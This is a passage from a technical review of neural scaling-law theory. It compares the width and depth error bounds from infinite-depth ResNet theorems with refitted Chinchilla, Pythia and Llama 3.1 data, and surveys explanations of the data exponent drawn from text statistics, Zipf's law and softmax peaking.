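This distance gives little weight to tokens that are very unlikely under both distributions. Changing two tokens' probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a distance of 0.20. Doubling the probability of a one-in-a-million token gives a distance of only 0.0008, even though that token's raw output score changes more than the scores in the first example.

The conjecture isn't fully settled. Gibson and Reisinger proved only an upper bound, whereas the conjecture is that the error really is this large. They also give only an informal argument for letting n go to infinity, the step that produces the 1/√n term. Their conditions, which keep n below constant multiples of m and Lm^(2/3), do allow widths that grow as L².

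Gibson and Reisinger say this shape is close to that of large models in practice. Chaintron (2026) listed the shapes of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in a talk also titled *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*. The terms below follow from those shapes if we ignore all constants.

| Parameters | L | n | m | 1/L | √(n/(Lm)) | n/(Lm) | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.0089 | 0.016 |
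| 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.0036 | 0.011 |
| 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.0024 | 0.008 |

The Llama 3.1 family doesn't follow the recommended rule that width n should grow in proportion to the square of depth L. From the smallest model to the largest, L grew 3.9 times and n grew 4 times, but under that rule n would have grown 15.5 times. In the largest model, however, n is close to L², which is 15,876.

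### Data with many directions

The 1/√n term assumes that the data has a limited number of dimensions. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, replaced it with a term that depends on the spectrum of the data:

the smallest value, over all r up to n, of √(λ_(r+1) + λ_(r+2) + …) + √(r/n).

Here λ_j are the eigenvalues of a covariance that combines the inputs with the output embedding. In the formula, the embedding represents the r leading directions with a distortion of √(r/n) and loses the rest. If the data has only r directions, nothing is lost and the error falls as 1/√n, as before.

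For a power-law spectrum, λ_j = j^(−a), the lost part is about r^(−(a−1)/2). The two parts are equal when r = n^(1/a), which gives an error of n^(−(a−1)/(2a)). For a = 1.5 the error is n^(−1/6), which shrinks much more slowly than n^(−1/2). Repeating the best-shape calculation with this rate gives a bound of only N^(−1/14) for hidden states.

If the other initial weights are Gaussian, aligning the initial embedding with the n leading directions of the data improves the rate. The distortion disappears and only the tail beyond direction n remains, so the squared error is at most of order n^(−(a−1)), the same power as the tail of missing features in the regression models. The spectrum of the data can therefore affect the convergence rate even at a fixed training time, at least in the upper bound. In experiments, the outputs again converged faster than the bound, so these exponents may be too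 pessimistic for predictions.

This paper also dropped the gradient clipping and the requirement that m grow at least in proportion to n. Chaintron and colleagues had considered grouping layers together to remove the condition on m, but expected this to lose the right dependence on n. They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument in one prompt.

### From output error to loss

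A scaling law describes the loss, so we need to convert the output error into a loss error. If the loss is smooth, a small change δ in the output changes the loss by at most a constant times |δ|. The gap between a network's loss and the infinite network's is therefore at most of the same order as the output error, which is N^(−1/5) if the conjecture is right. At this rate, halving the gap takes 32 times as many parameters, while halving the size term of the refitted Chinchilla curve takes about 7.4 times as many.

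The March theorem concerns predictions on the training inputs, but the scaling law is about new text. We can extend the theorem to a test input by adding that input to the training set with a loss that is always zero. The theorem then covers the network's prediction on it, and the input doesn't affect training except by rescaling the learning rate.

The bound may be too loose for the average loss. In the argument for the 1/n correction at fixed depth, random deviations of size 1/√n mostly cancel, so the average loss changes by only about 1/n.

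The following estimate applies this idea to the conjectured output error. It is this reference's own heuristic, not a published result. Suppose that the 1/√n deviation averages to zero over random initialisations, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. It then affects the average loss only through its square and this remainder, both of order 1/n. The other two terms don't cancel, so the average gap in loss is of order

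1/n + n/(Lm) + 1/L.

With N proportional to Lmn, the middle term is n²/N. Setting it equal to 1/n gives n = N^(1/3) and Lm = N^(2/3), so the gap shrinks as N^(−1/3) if L is at least N^(1/3). If m must also be at least n, then n, m and L must all grow in proportion to N^(1/3). The Llama 3.1 models keep width and depth roughly in proportion. If widths grew as L² instead, the gap would shrink only as N^(−1/5) because of the 1/L term.

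The result is close to the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, but it assumes that the 1/√n deviation averages to zero. The theorems limit the size of the deviation but don't show that its mean is zero. There is some reason to believe this for Gaussian weights and low-dimensional data, because the infinite-depth network's predictions then depend on the random embeddings only through inner products. Each inner product is an average over n coordinates and has the correct mean, so a smooth function of them has a bias of order 1/n. But if the deviation had a mean of order 1/√n for some other reason, the rate would fall back to N^(−1/5). Rare explosions could also dominate the average, as in Chizat's networks, and data with a slowly falling spectrum would change the 1/√n term itself.

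Researchers could test the premise by training many networks of each size from different initialisations and averaging their outputs. The gap between the average and the limit should shrink as 1/n once n/(Lm) and 1/L are small enough. The test needs many runs because individual networks would still differ from the limit by about 1/√n, or N^(−1/6) at the best shape for the average loss, and their losses could vary by as much. Most published scaling fits use only one run for each combination of size and data, so if the variation were that large, it would hide an average gap of N^(−1/3).

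### A fixed number of steps

All these theorems fix the number of training steps, K, and then let the network grow. The constant in front of the bound depends on K because an error in the predictions changes the next update, which adds to the error in later predictions. In the March paper, the constant grows faster than exponentially in both the number of steps and the number of training examples. The later paper by Chaintron and colleagues removes the dependence on the number of examples and allows training on the full data distribution, but its constants may still grow exponentially or faster with K.

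Even if the constant grew only exponentially with the number of steps K, the bound would be useless for long training. If the constant were e^(0.1K), each step would increase the possible error by about 10 per cent. For a network with a billion parameters, the bound e^(0.1K) × N^(−1/5) would exceed 1 after about 41 steps. The bound would stay small only if K grew no faster than the logarithm of N.

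The later paper's sampling term also contains a logarithm raised to the power (K+2)/2. For the shape of the largest Llama model, 15 steps and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this factor is about 2 × 10^12 if we set the unknown constant inside the logarithm to 1. Gibson and Reisinger avoid logarithms raised to powers that grow with K, though their other constants still depend on K.

The experiments with 15 and 100 steps show that actual errors are far smaller than these worst cases. The theorems are useful for predicting how the error depends on n, m and L, but provide little information about its absolute size. It is unknown whether the same powers hold after the many thousands of steps that a language model needs, and Chaintron says Chizat's bound agrees with experiment for small K.

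A scaling law in compute also has to describe something that these bounds leave out. We can write the loss of a finite network as

loss of the infinite network after K steps on the same data + gap due to finite size.

The theorems bound the gap between finite and infinite networks, but they don't determine how the infinite network's loss falls with more steps or data. If K and the batch size stay fixed, compute grows only in proportion to N, and the total loss levels off at the infinite network's loss after K steps. Along a compute-optimal curve, both the gap and the infinite network's loss change.

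Theorems that fix K while the network grows also describe only early training. In the regression model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, the gap shrinks as 1/n during this stage. The theorems don't rule out a slower, data-dependent rate at the end of a real training run.

Extending the bounds to such a run would require much better control of the constant. Suppose the constant grew only as K^p for some power p. With 20 tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, K grows in proportion to N, so the bound on outputs scales as N^(p−1/5). This bound shrinks as N grows only if p is below 1/5, so training ten times as long would have to increase the constant by less than a factor of about 1.6.

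## Measured effects of width and depth in language models

The limit theorems give width and depth separate error terms, whereas the usual fits to language models combine them in one parameter count, N. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the size term in two and refitted the Chinchilla runs with

loss = E + c/n^p + c′/L^q + B/D^β,

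where n is the width of the main stream and L the number of layers. They got p = 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, q = 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and β = 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. If the first two exponents are really 1, the loss of a well-proportioned model falls as N^(−1/3), close to the fitted Chinchilla exponent.

### Isolating the depth term

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues took the reconstructed Chinchilla losses, looked up each model's width and depth in the original paper, and fitted all seven constants together. They isolated the depth term by subtracting the fitted floor, width term and data term from each measured loss, then plotted the remainder against the depth L. The remainder falls roughly as 1/L, but the plot isn't an independent check, because everything they subtracted came from the same fit.

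The information about depth comes from models that differ in depth more than their widths would suggest, and the effect of depth is small. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) later fitted a depth term of 2.98/L nats for L layers, so going from 20 to 40 layers lowers the loss by about 0.075 nats. Two depth terms with exponents of 0.9 and 1.5 that agree at 20 layers differ by only 0.027 nats at 40. Changing the loss floor or the width coefficient in the fit can offset much of that difference, and the reconstructed losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats.

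The wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, with depth L growing roughly as n^0.67. If every model followed this rule exactly, a depth term in L^(−1.2) would be equivalent to a width term in n^(−0.80), and no fit could reliably distinguish separate width and depth terms from a single power of n. The effect of depth can be estimated only from the scatter around this rule, so its standard error is almost four times that for width.

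Resampling the runs 200 times gave a much narrower result for depth, with a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The same data seem unlikely to support both ± 0.02 and ± 0.3. The refits may have stopped close to their starting values, as they did in the original Chinchilla analysis, so the wider interval seems safer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also held out a random fifth of the runs and predicted their losses to within 0.4 per cent, as accurately as those of the runs they had fitted. Because the held-out runs were random, they test predictions within the fitted range but not for larger models.

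### Overlapping features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism for the width exponent. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. It can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

One study used a small network that compresses a list of up to 10,240 features into n numbers and tries to recover the list. Changing a penalty on the size of the weights controlled how much the directions representing the features overlapped, which is called superposition. With little superposition, the network stores the most frequent features and drops the rest. If feature k has frequency k^(−a), the loss is the same tail sum as in the regression models, so its exponent depends on the data.

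With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. When one feature is active, the network also picks up a false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with the active one's, and the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap. Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among 50,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least 0.031, and in 4,000 dimensions the minimum is 0.015. The squares are 0.00098 and 0.00023, so the minimum squared overlap falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The measured loss exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies were very uneven, with a above about 1.5, and for tokens in real text a is close to 1.

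Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, the average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as n^(−0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count N grew as n^2.52, so a loss term that falls as N^(−0.35) falls as n^(−0.88 ± 0.06).

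The overlaps show that the models have the geometry the theory requires, but not that interference causes the loss, since random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/n. The loss exponents are even less specific to interference. Depth grew along with width in these families, as Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge, so the exponent of 0.91 describes the effect of both. Random fluctuations around an infinite-width limit would also give an exponent of 1, although that argument assumes a fixed training set.

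### Averaging over similar layers

For depth, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare three ways in which a residual network could use its layers:

- Hierarchical composition: each layer builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's output.
- Smooth dynamics: the layers are small steps along a smooth path, as in Euler's method.
- Ensemble averaging: many layers make noisy estimates of the same update, and their errors partly cancel.

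To tell these apart, they ran about 2 million tokens of web text through trained models and measured the angle by which each layer turned the running state. In a 24-layer Pythia model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees and the middle layers by roughly 26. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the updates were spread evenly over the middle layers. The remaining tokens, mostly the first ones in their documents, stopped changing early. Under hierarchical composition, many simple inputs should stop changing early, and a deeper model should repeat the early layers of a shallower one and add new ones. But in deeper models, all the middle layers made smaller updates, roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers.

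Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, whereas they would be nearly parallel along a smooth path. Averaging still requires the updates to share a common part, perhaps a small one, that accumulates while the errors cancel. If their directions were completely random, updates of size 1/L would cancel almost entirely in a very deep network, as they do before training under the 1/L rule.

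Smooth dynamics and averaging predict different exponents for how loss depends on the number of layers, L. Under averaging, each layer contributes an independent error of about 1/L, and the L errors add up to √L × 1/L = L^(−1/2). The loss is quadratic in small errors around its minimum, so it rises by about 1/L. Under smooth dynamics, each layer contributes an error of 1/L². If these errors are independent, they add up to √L × 1/L² = L^(−3/2), and the loss rises by about L^(−3).

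In experiments with small residual networks, students with 6 to 48 blocks learned to imitate a teacher with 128 blocks. When all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, which moves the state along a smooth path, fully trained students had a depth exponent near 3. When the teacher's blocks had independent weights, which moves the state in a random walk, students had an exponent near 1. Giving the students a more accurate integration scheme raised the first exponent to about 4 but left the second near 1, as expected if the students of the random-walk teacher were averaging.

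The measured exponent of about 1 in language models therefore favours averaging, but the same experiments leave another explanation open. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and kept it far longer when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, as they often are for the next token in text. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues discount this case because they are interested in depth scaling after training has converged, and they include the effects of short training in the data term of their formula. That is valid only if those effects don't depend on depth, but they did depend on it in the student networks.

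The first and last layers behave differently from the rest, so another fit to the Chinchilla runs used L − 2 in place of the number of layers, L. The depth exponent moved to 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the prediction for averaging.

They allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they corrupted the name of the Space Needle in a sentence about its location, then restored one internal state at a time. The model again answered Seattle when they restored the state at the landmark's name in any of a range of earlier layers, or at the word "downtown" in any of a range of later layers. The test used one sentence and one model, because smaller Pythia models rarely gave the right answer even without the corruption.

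### The one-third law

Liu and Gore set both exponents to exactly 1 and ask which shape is best for a given number of parameters. With unlimited data, the loss above the floor is c/n + c′/L. Since N is about 12n²L, we can replace L by N/(12n²), which gives

c/n + 12c′n²/N.

The first term falls with width and the second rises, because extra width leaves fewer parameters for depth. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

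n³ = cN/(24c′), and therefore n/L = c/(2c′).

Width and depth should both grow as N^(1/3), in a fixed ratio. Substituting these values back gives a loss above the floor of

3^(4/3) × c^(2/3) × c′^(1/3) × N^(−1/3).

The width term is twice the depth term at the best shape, because widening the network by 1 per cent adds twice as many parameters as deepening it by 1 per cent.

For the Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore estimate c = 381 and c′ = 2.98, so the best ratio of width to depth is about 64. The table shows what these constants imply, in nats per token.

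| N | Best width | Best depth | Width term | Depth term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,750 | 27 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.327 |
| 8 billion | 3,490 | 55 | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.164 |
| 64 billion | 6,990 | 109 | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.082 |

Each eightfold increase in N doubles both dimensions and halves the total. Bordelon and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that existing theory couldn't justify the common practice of keeping the ratio of depth to width fixed. The one-third law justifies it if the two exponents are equal.

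For general exponents p and q, the same calculation gives N^(−pq/(p + 2q)). The February estimates of p = 0.98 and q = 1.2 give an exponent of 0.35, which matches the refitted Chinchilla exponent. Varying q between 0.9 and 1.5 gives exponents between 0.32 and 0.37, so the large uncertainty about q hardly affects the prediction.

For the same reason, the agreement is poor evidence for the depth law. In models whose depth grows as n^0.67, N grows as n^2.67. If depth made no difference and the loss above the floor were c/n, that loss would fall as N^(−0.37). The refitted exponent, 0.35 with a standard error of 0.02, is consistent with this.

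### Checks on three model families

Liu and Gore tested the law on Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at 1 for width and depth, or one third for N, and estimated only the coefficients and the floor. A good fit shows that these exponents are compatible with the data, but others might fit equally well, so they repeated the Chinchilla and Farseer fits with free exponents.

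| Models | Losses in the fit | Size exponents when free | Best ratio n/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 | Not fitted | 37 ± 7 |
| Chinchilla | 235 | 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth | 64 ± 6 |
| Farseer | 324 | 0.30 ± 0.01 for N | Not identifiable |

The Pythia test is the weakest. Liu and Gore extrapolated each model's training curve to estimate its loss after unlimited training, dropped the two smallest models, and fitted three constants to the six remaining estimates.

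The Chinchilla result is better supported, although the free width exponent is two standard errors below 1. The two free exponents imply N^(−0.30) scaling at the best shape. A separate fit that uses N and ignores shape gives a size coefficient of 374, compared with the 327 implied by c and c′. Some difference is expected because models that miss the best ratio have a higher loss and the fit in N has a slightly lower floor.

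In the Farseer models, width is exactly proportional to depth. They can therefore be used to test the one-third law in N, but not to separate its two parts, c/n and c′/L, which are then proportional to each other. Fitted as a free parameter, the exponent is 0.30, about three standard errors below one third. This value also depends on adding the size and data terms. The law with an outer power gave an exponent of only about 0.13 for the same runs.

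The choice of which runs to leave out also matters. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped the 40 Chinchilla runs with the highest losses and kept 203. After trying different cutoffs, they chose 40 because the standard error of the depth exponent had just begun to rise from its minimum. Most of the dropped runs had little training, and removing more left the exponents about the same. Liu and Gore instead dropped the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data, and 80 high-loss runs from Farseer.

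The stated reason is sound, since the formula is supposed to hold only for large, well-trained models. But the analysts' choices changed the data exponent for Chinchilla from 0.30 ± 0.01 in the February fit to 0.34 ± 0.01 in the June fit, a difference of several times the stated error. Selecting runs by their loss can also introduce a bias, because a run near the cutoff stays in the fit if chance lowered its loss and drops out if chance raised it.

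The predicted ratio of 64 is hard to test on existing models because the loss changes little near the optimum. Liu and Gore say that any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5 per cent to the loss above the floor at the compute-optimal point, though their formula gives about 7 per cent at the two ends. The Llama 3.1 models, with ratios between 102 and 130, are well inside this range. The small change in loss is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little.

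### Other evidence on shape

An older theory, from *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020), predicts a different role for depth. It covers a simplified transformer without softmax, ReLU or normalisation, and measures capacity by separation rank, which describes how strongly the output can depend on interactions between two halves of the input. Up to about log₃ n layers, this rank grows doubly exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Beyond that depth, depth and width contribute about equally.

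Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues take this kind of theory to imply a loss term that decays exponentially with depth, so that the best depth grows only as the logarithm of width. The theorem concerns which functions a network can represent and contains no formula for the loss. Liu and colleagues argue against an exponential term because it would add logarithmic corrections to the power law in N, and fits don't seem to need those corrections. Their argument assumes that designers chose nearly optimal shapes, and Liu and colleagues admit they don't know whether the Chinchilla team did.

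Levine and colleagues also found experimental support for the logarithm. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and found the width at which each depth began to perform worse than the next. The logarithm of this width rose almost exactly linearly with depth. At large sizes, extrapolating this line gives very different network shapes from the one-third law.

| N | Best shape, Levine and colleagues | Best shape, one-third law |
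|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 42 layers, width 1,550 | 30 layers, width 1,910 |
| 175 billion | 80 layers, width 13,500 | 153 layers, width 9,770 |
| 1 trillion | 95 layers, width 30,100 | 273 layers, width 17,500 |

If the one-third law is right, the shape Levine and colleagues recommend for a trillion parameters has a size term about 36 per cent above the minimum. The difference is only 0.012 nats, so even a direct comparison at this size would need very precise measurements.

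Experiments that deliberately vary the shape avoid the problem of width and depth growing together, but so far their results differ. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, instead of one third each. If width and depth contribute separate power-law terms to the loss, the depth exponent is only about 0.6 times the width exponent. Sun and colleagues don't offer the result as a rule for large models, because their models were tiny and read text one byte at a time, and they did not tune the training separately for each depth.

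Outside language, *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) studies transformers that plan delivery routes. It reports exponents of 0.98 to 1.05 when only depth varies and 0.24 to 0.40 when only width varies. The width exponents stay below 1 even if we double them to convert from parameters to width. Inverse scaling may therefore be quite general for depth, but evidently not for width.

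In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With 16 layers, the loss fell from 3.929 at width 256 to 3.435 at 512, 3.128 at 1,024 and 3.049 at 1,536. Fitting a term c/n, where n is the width, to each successive drop gives c = 253, 314 and 243, so the loss fell roughly as 1/n at fixed depth. At a fixed width of 512, the loss fell as depth increased to 16 layers but rose by 0.033 nats between 16 and 24 layers, where the Chinchilla constants predict a fall of 0.062. Near 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a wider 32-layer model, although the same constants predict almost equal losses.

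A term that always falls with depth can't produce these increases. However, Fahim and Karim used one learning rate and one random seed for every model, and they give two different parameter counts for the 64-layer model. The best learning rate often shifts with depth unless the designer scales each block's update correctly, so the deeper models may have trained badly. If so, the increases would be optimisation error and should disappear in a sweep over depth at fixed width, with the learning rate tuned at every depth.

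## Whether exponents come from the data or from the network

A larger network can remove only the loss caused by limited width and depth. The data term B/D^β remains, and the limit theorems don't determine it. The older of two competing explanations, which includes the linear models with power-law spectra, is that β reflects the statistics of the data. The newer one is that β comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and should be about one third for almost any data.

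### An exponent predicted from text

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (February 2026), Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues predicted β from two measurable properties of a text. The first is how quickly extra context makes the next token more predictable. After j tokens of context, the next token's entropy exceeds its limit by about j^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance j between them, which they describe by j^(−κ). To measure the correlation, they counted how often each pair of tokens occurs j positions apart, subtracted the frequency expected by chance, and took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix.

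The prediction follows in four steps:

1. A sample of D tokens gives these correlations with a random error of about D^(−1/2).
2. A correlation at distance j stands out from the error only if j^(−κ) is larger than D^(−1/2). The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a horizon of about D^(1/(2κ)) tokens.
3. Suppose the model quickly learns to use everything within the horizon. Its loss is then close to the entropy of the next token given that much context, which exceeds the floor by the horizon to the power −γ.
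4. The loss above the floor therefore falls as D^(−γ/(2κ)), so β = γ/(2κ).

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | κ | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

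On TinyStories, a hundredfold increase in data should make the horizon about 14 times longer and reduce the loss above the floor to 43 per cent of its previous value.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The 95 per cent interval for the measured slope overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all 8 points on WikiText. When they plotted the loss separately for each context length, the curves for longer contexts started to fall only at larger D, as the horizon argument requires. Dividing D by j^(2κ) and multiplying the loss by j^γ made all the curves nearly coincide.

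This is the only theory so far to derive the data exponent of a language model from measurements of text with no free parameters. The result still depends on the network in two ways. First, γ is estimated from the losses of trained models, because the long contexts in a text can't all be counted. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so γ is probably a property of the text. Second, the assumption in step 3 depends on the network. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss within the horizon fell faster than the overall loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

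The tests cover only short horizons, a few tens of tokens even with the most data, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the κ in the table describes only the shorter distances. If the theory is right, β should change once the horizon passes about 32 tokens.

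Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the raw loss, without subtracting the floor, and compared β with the slope of the raw learning curve, so neither exponent is directly comparable with the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37. If the loss falls towards its floor as a power law with exponent one third, the local slope of the raw curve is 0.185 where the floor makes up about 45 per cent of the loss, and 0.141 where it makes up 58 per cent. The gap between the predicted exponents and one third could therefore come partly from the fitting.

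### From word frequencies to entropy

In linguistics, Hilberg's hypothesis described the decay of entropy with context around 1990. Under this hypothesis, the entropy of a text of t tokens is ht plus a term that grows as t^η, where h is the long-run entropy per token and η is between 0 and 1. The entropy of each further token then exceeds h by an amount that shrinks roughly as t^(−(1−η)), so Cagnetta's γ is 1 − η.

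*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects the hypothesis to word frequencies. According to Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency of about k^(−a), with a close to 1. The argument is simplest for an artificial text that Dębowski calls a Santa Fe process. Each token names a fact and gives its value, 0 or 1. Fact k appears with frequency k^(−a), where a is above 1, and a coin toss sets its value before the text begins. A reader can't predict a fact's value the first time it appears, but can always predict it afterwards.

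After D tokens, the reader has seen about D^(1/a) different facts, a relationship known as Heaps' law. The chance that the next token names a new fact is the combined frequency of the facts not yet seen, which is of order D^(−(1−1/a)). Each new fact adds ln 2 nats to the loss, so the excess loss falls as the same power of D. If a network has unlimited data but can store only N facts, its excess loss falls as N^(−(a−1)). For a = 1.25, the exponents are 0.20 for data and 0.25 for network size.

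These are again the exponents of linear regression with equal weights, and the refitted Chinchilla values contradict the relation between them. Dębowski cites Hoffmann and colleagues, among others, to support the claim that the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent, but for the Chinchilla runs this is true only in the original fit.

For more general texts, Dębowski proved only inequalities. If Hilberg's hypothesis holds, the data exponent is at most 1 − η and the size exponent is at most (1 − η)/η, because even a perfect learner can get no more from training on D tokens than from reading them as context. Size here means the information stored in the parameters rather than the number of parameters, and the theorem depends on an assumption about compute that Dębowski considers fragile.

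The limits depend heavily on the estimate of η:

| Source of η | η | Data exponent at most | Size exponent at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilberg's estimate, from very short texts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction by partial matching, a compression method | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

The Lempel–Ziv figures come from *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), which notes that the method had to assume h = 0. With Dębowski's value of η = 0.8, both refitted Chinchilla exponents are above the limit. A data exponent of 0.37 requires η to be at most 0.63. This conflict may arise because the compression methods miss structure that language models find, or because the Chinchilla models are too small to show the eventual exponents, which are the only ones the inequalities restrict.

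The entropy term may not be a power law. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed power law may appear only because the texts are finite. If so, the scaling laws derived from it would eventually fail too.

### Zipf's law and width

Word frequencies can also limit what a narrow network represents. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a full table of predictions has V² entries. The model instead represents each token by n fixed random numbers and trains only the nV weights that turn those numbers into predictions. Its regret is its squared error minus the full table's.

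With enough data, the regret depends on the width n and the Zipf exponent a in one of three ways:

- If a is above 1, the regret falls as n^(−(a−1)), the tail sum of rare tokens.
- If a is exactly 1, it falls as ln(V/n)/ln V while n is much smaller than V.
- If a is below 1, it hardly falls until n is a fixed fraction of V.

The power law appears only in the first case, and Enoch and Dohmatob measured a = 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText, both outside that case. Their formulas closely matched the regret on both datasets, so the experiments support the theory but don't show a power law.

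The case a = 1 is close to the measured values and shows how a logarithm could be mistaken for a power law. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the formula gives a regret of 0.43 at a width of 500 and 0.21 at 5,000. The local slope increases from 0.22 to 0.43 over that range, so a fit to a few widths could easily give an exponent near one third. The regret is zero when the width equals the vocabulary size. A real network also learns its token representations and uses more than one token of context, so the model provides little direct evidence about language models.

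### One third from softmax

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive an exponent that doesn't depend on a power law in the data. Their model is a single layer that gives each possible answer a score and applies softmax. The correct distributions are peaked, meaning one answer usually has nearly all the probability. To match them, the layer has to produce large differences between its scores.

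Suppose the layer already ranks the answers correctly and only the overall scale s of its scores has to grow. Its loss is small unless the best two answers have nearly equal scores. At scale s, an input counts as a near-tie if its gap, measured before scaling, is less than about 1/s. The fraction of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and each adds a loss of order one. The rest is calculus:

1. The loss is about 1/s, so its slope with respect to s is about 1/s².
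2. Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to that slope, so ds/dt = 1/s².
3. Integrating gives s³ = 3t, so s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

Halving the loss takes eight times as much training, measured by t, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the learning rate is constant, t is proportional to the number of steps. With one pass over the data and a fixed batch size, t is also proportional to D, which gives β = 1/3.

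The result requires near-ties in the data to be about as common at very small gaps as at slightly larger ones. If their density instead shrank in proportion to the gap, the same calculation would give a loss of 1/s² and an exponent of 1/2. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore expect the condition to hold for complex and diverse data, because the inputs then vary continuously (*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, 2026). So the exponent depends on the data, but only through a property that most data sets probably share.

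The power law also holds only while s is large but still far below its target. Close to the target, the loss falls exponentially. Liu and colleagues estimate that the power law starts at a scale of about 4.55 for a language model's vocabulary, and that matching the entropy of text requires a scale of at least 6.87. If the scale grows as t^(1/3), going from 4.55 to 6.87 takes only 3.4 times as much training, which seems too short a range for a scaling law that covers several orders of magnitude. But the estimate treats all scores as independent Gaussian numbers, and many tokens in real text are far more predictable than average, so the true range may be much wider.

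In experiments, the single layer's loss approached the predicted power law when the target distributions were sharply peaked, and fell roughly exponentially when they were flat. Liu and colleagues also studied the Pythia language models, using copies saved at different stages of training and fitting each model's loss with its own floor. In a later analysis of four of these models, Liu and Gore let the exponent vary and obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37. With the floors subtracted, the loss curves for different model sizes nearly coincided.

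The original mechanism didn't explain why the scores in Pythia's output layer stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggested that the weights were changing direction instead of growing. The follow-up paper by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore proposes a different explanation, based on the softmax that transformers also use inside attention to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. In a small model with one softmax in the middle and one at the end, the loss followed the one-third law whenever either softmax had to learn sharply peaked distributions. In Pythia, the scores of some attention heads kept growing late in training with an exponent near one third, so attention may be slowing learning.

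### Changing only the data

One can test the two views by changing the data, keeping the network the same, and seeing whether the exponent changes. The Pythia fits can't distinguish between them because all the models were trained on the same collection of text. Liu and colleagues also found the one-third law in OLMo, a separate family of models, and in their single layer after they gave its inputs a power-law structure. The single-layer experiment tests their view directly and supports it, but in an artificial model.

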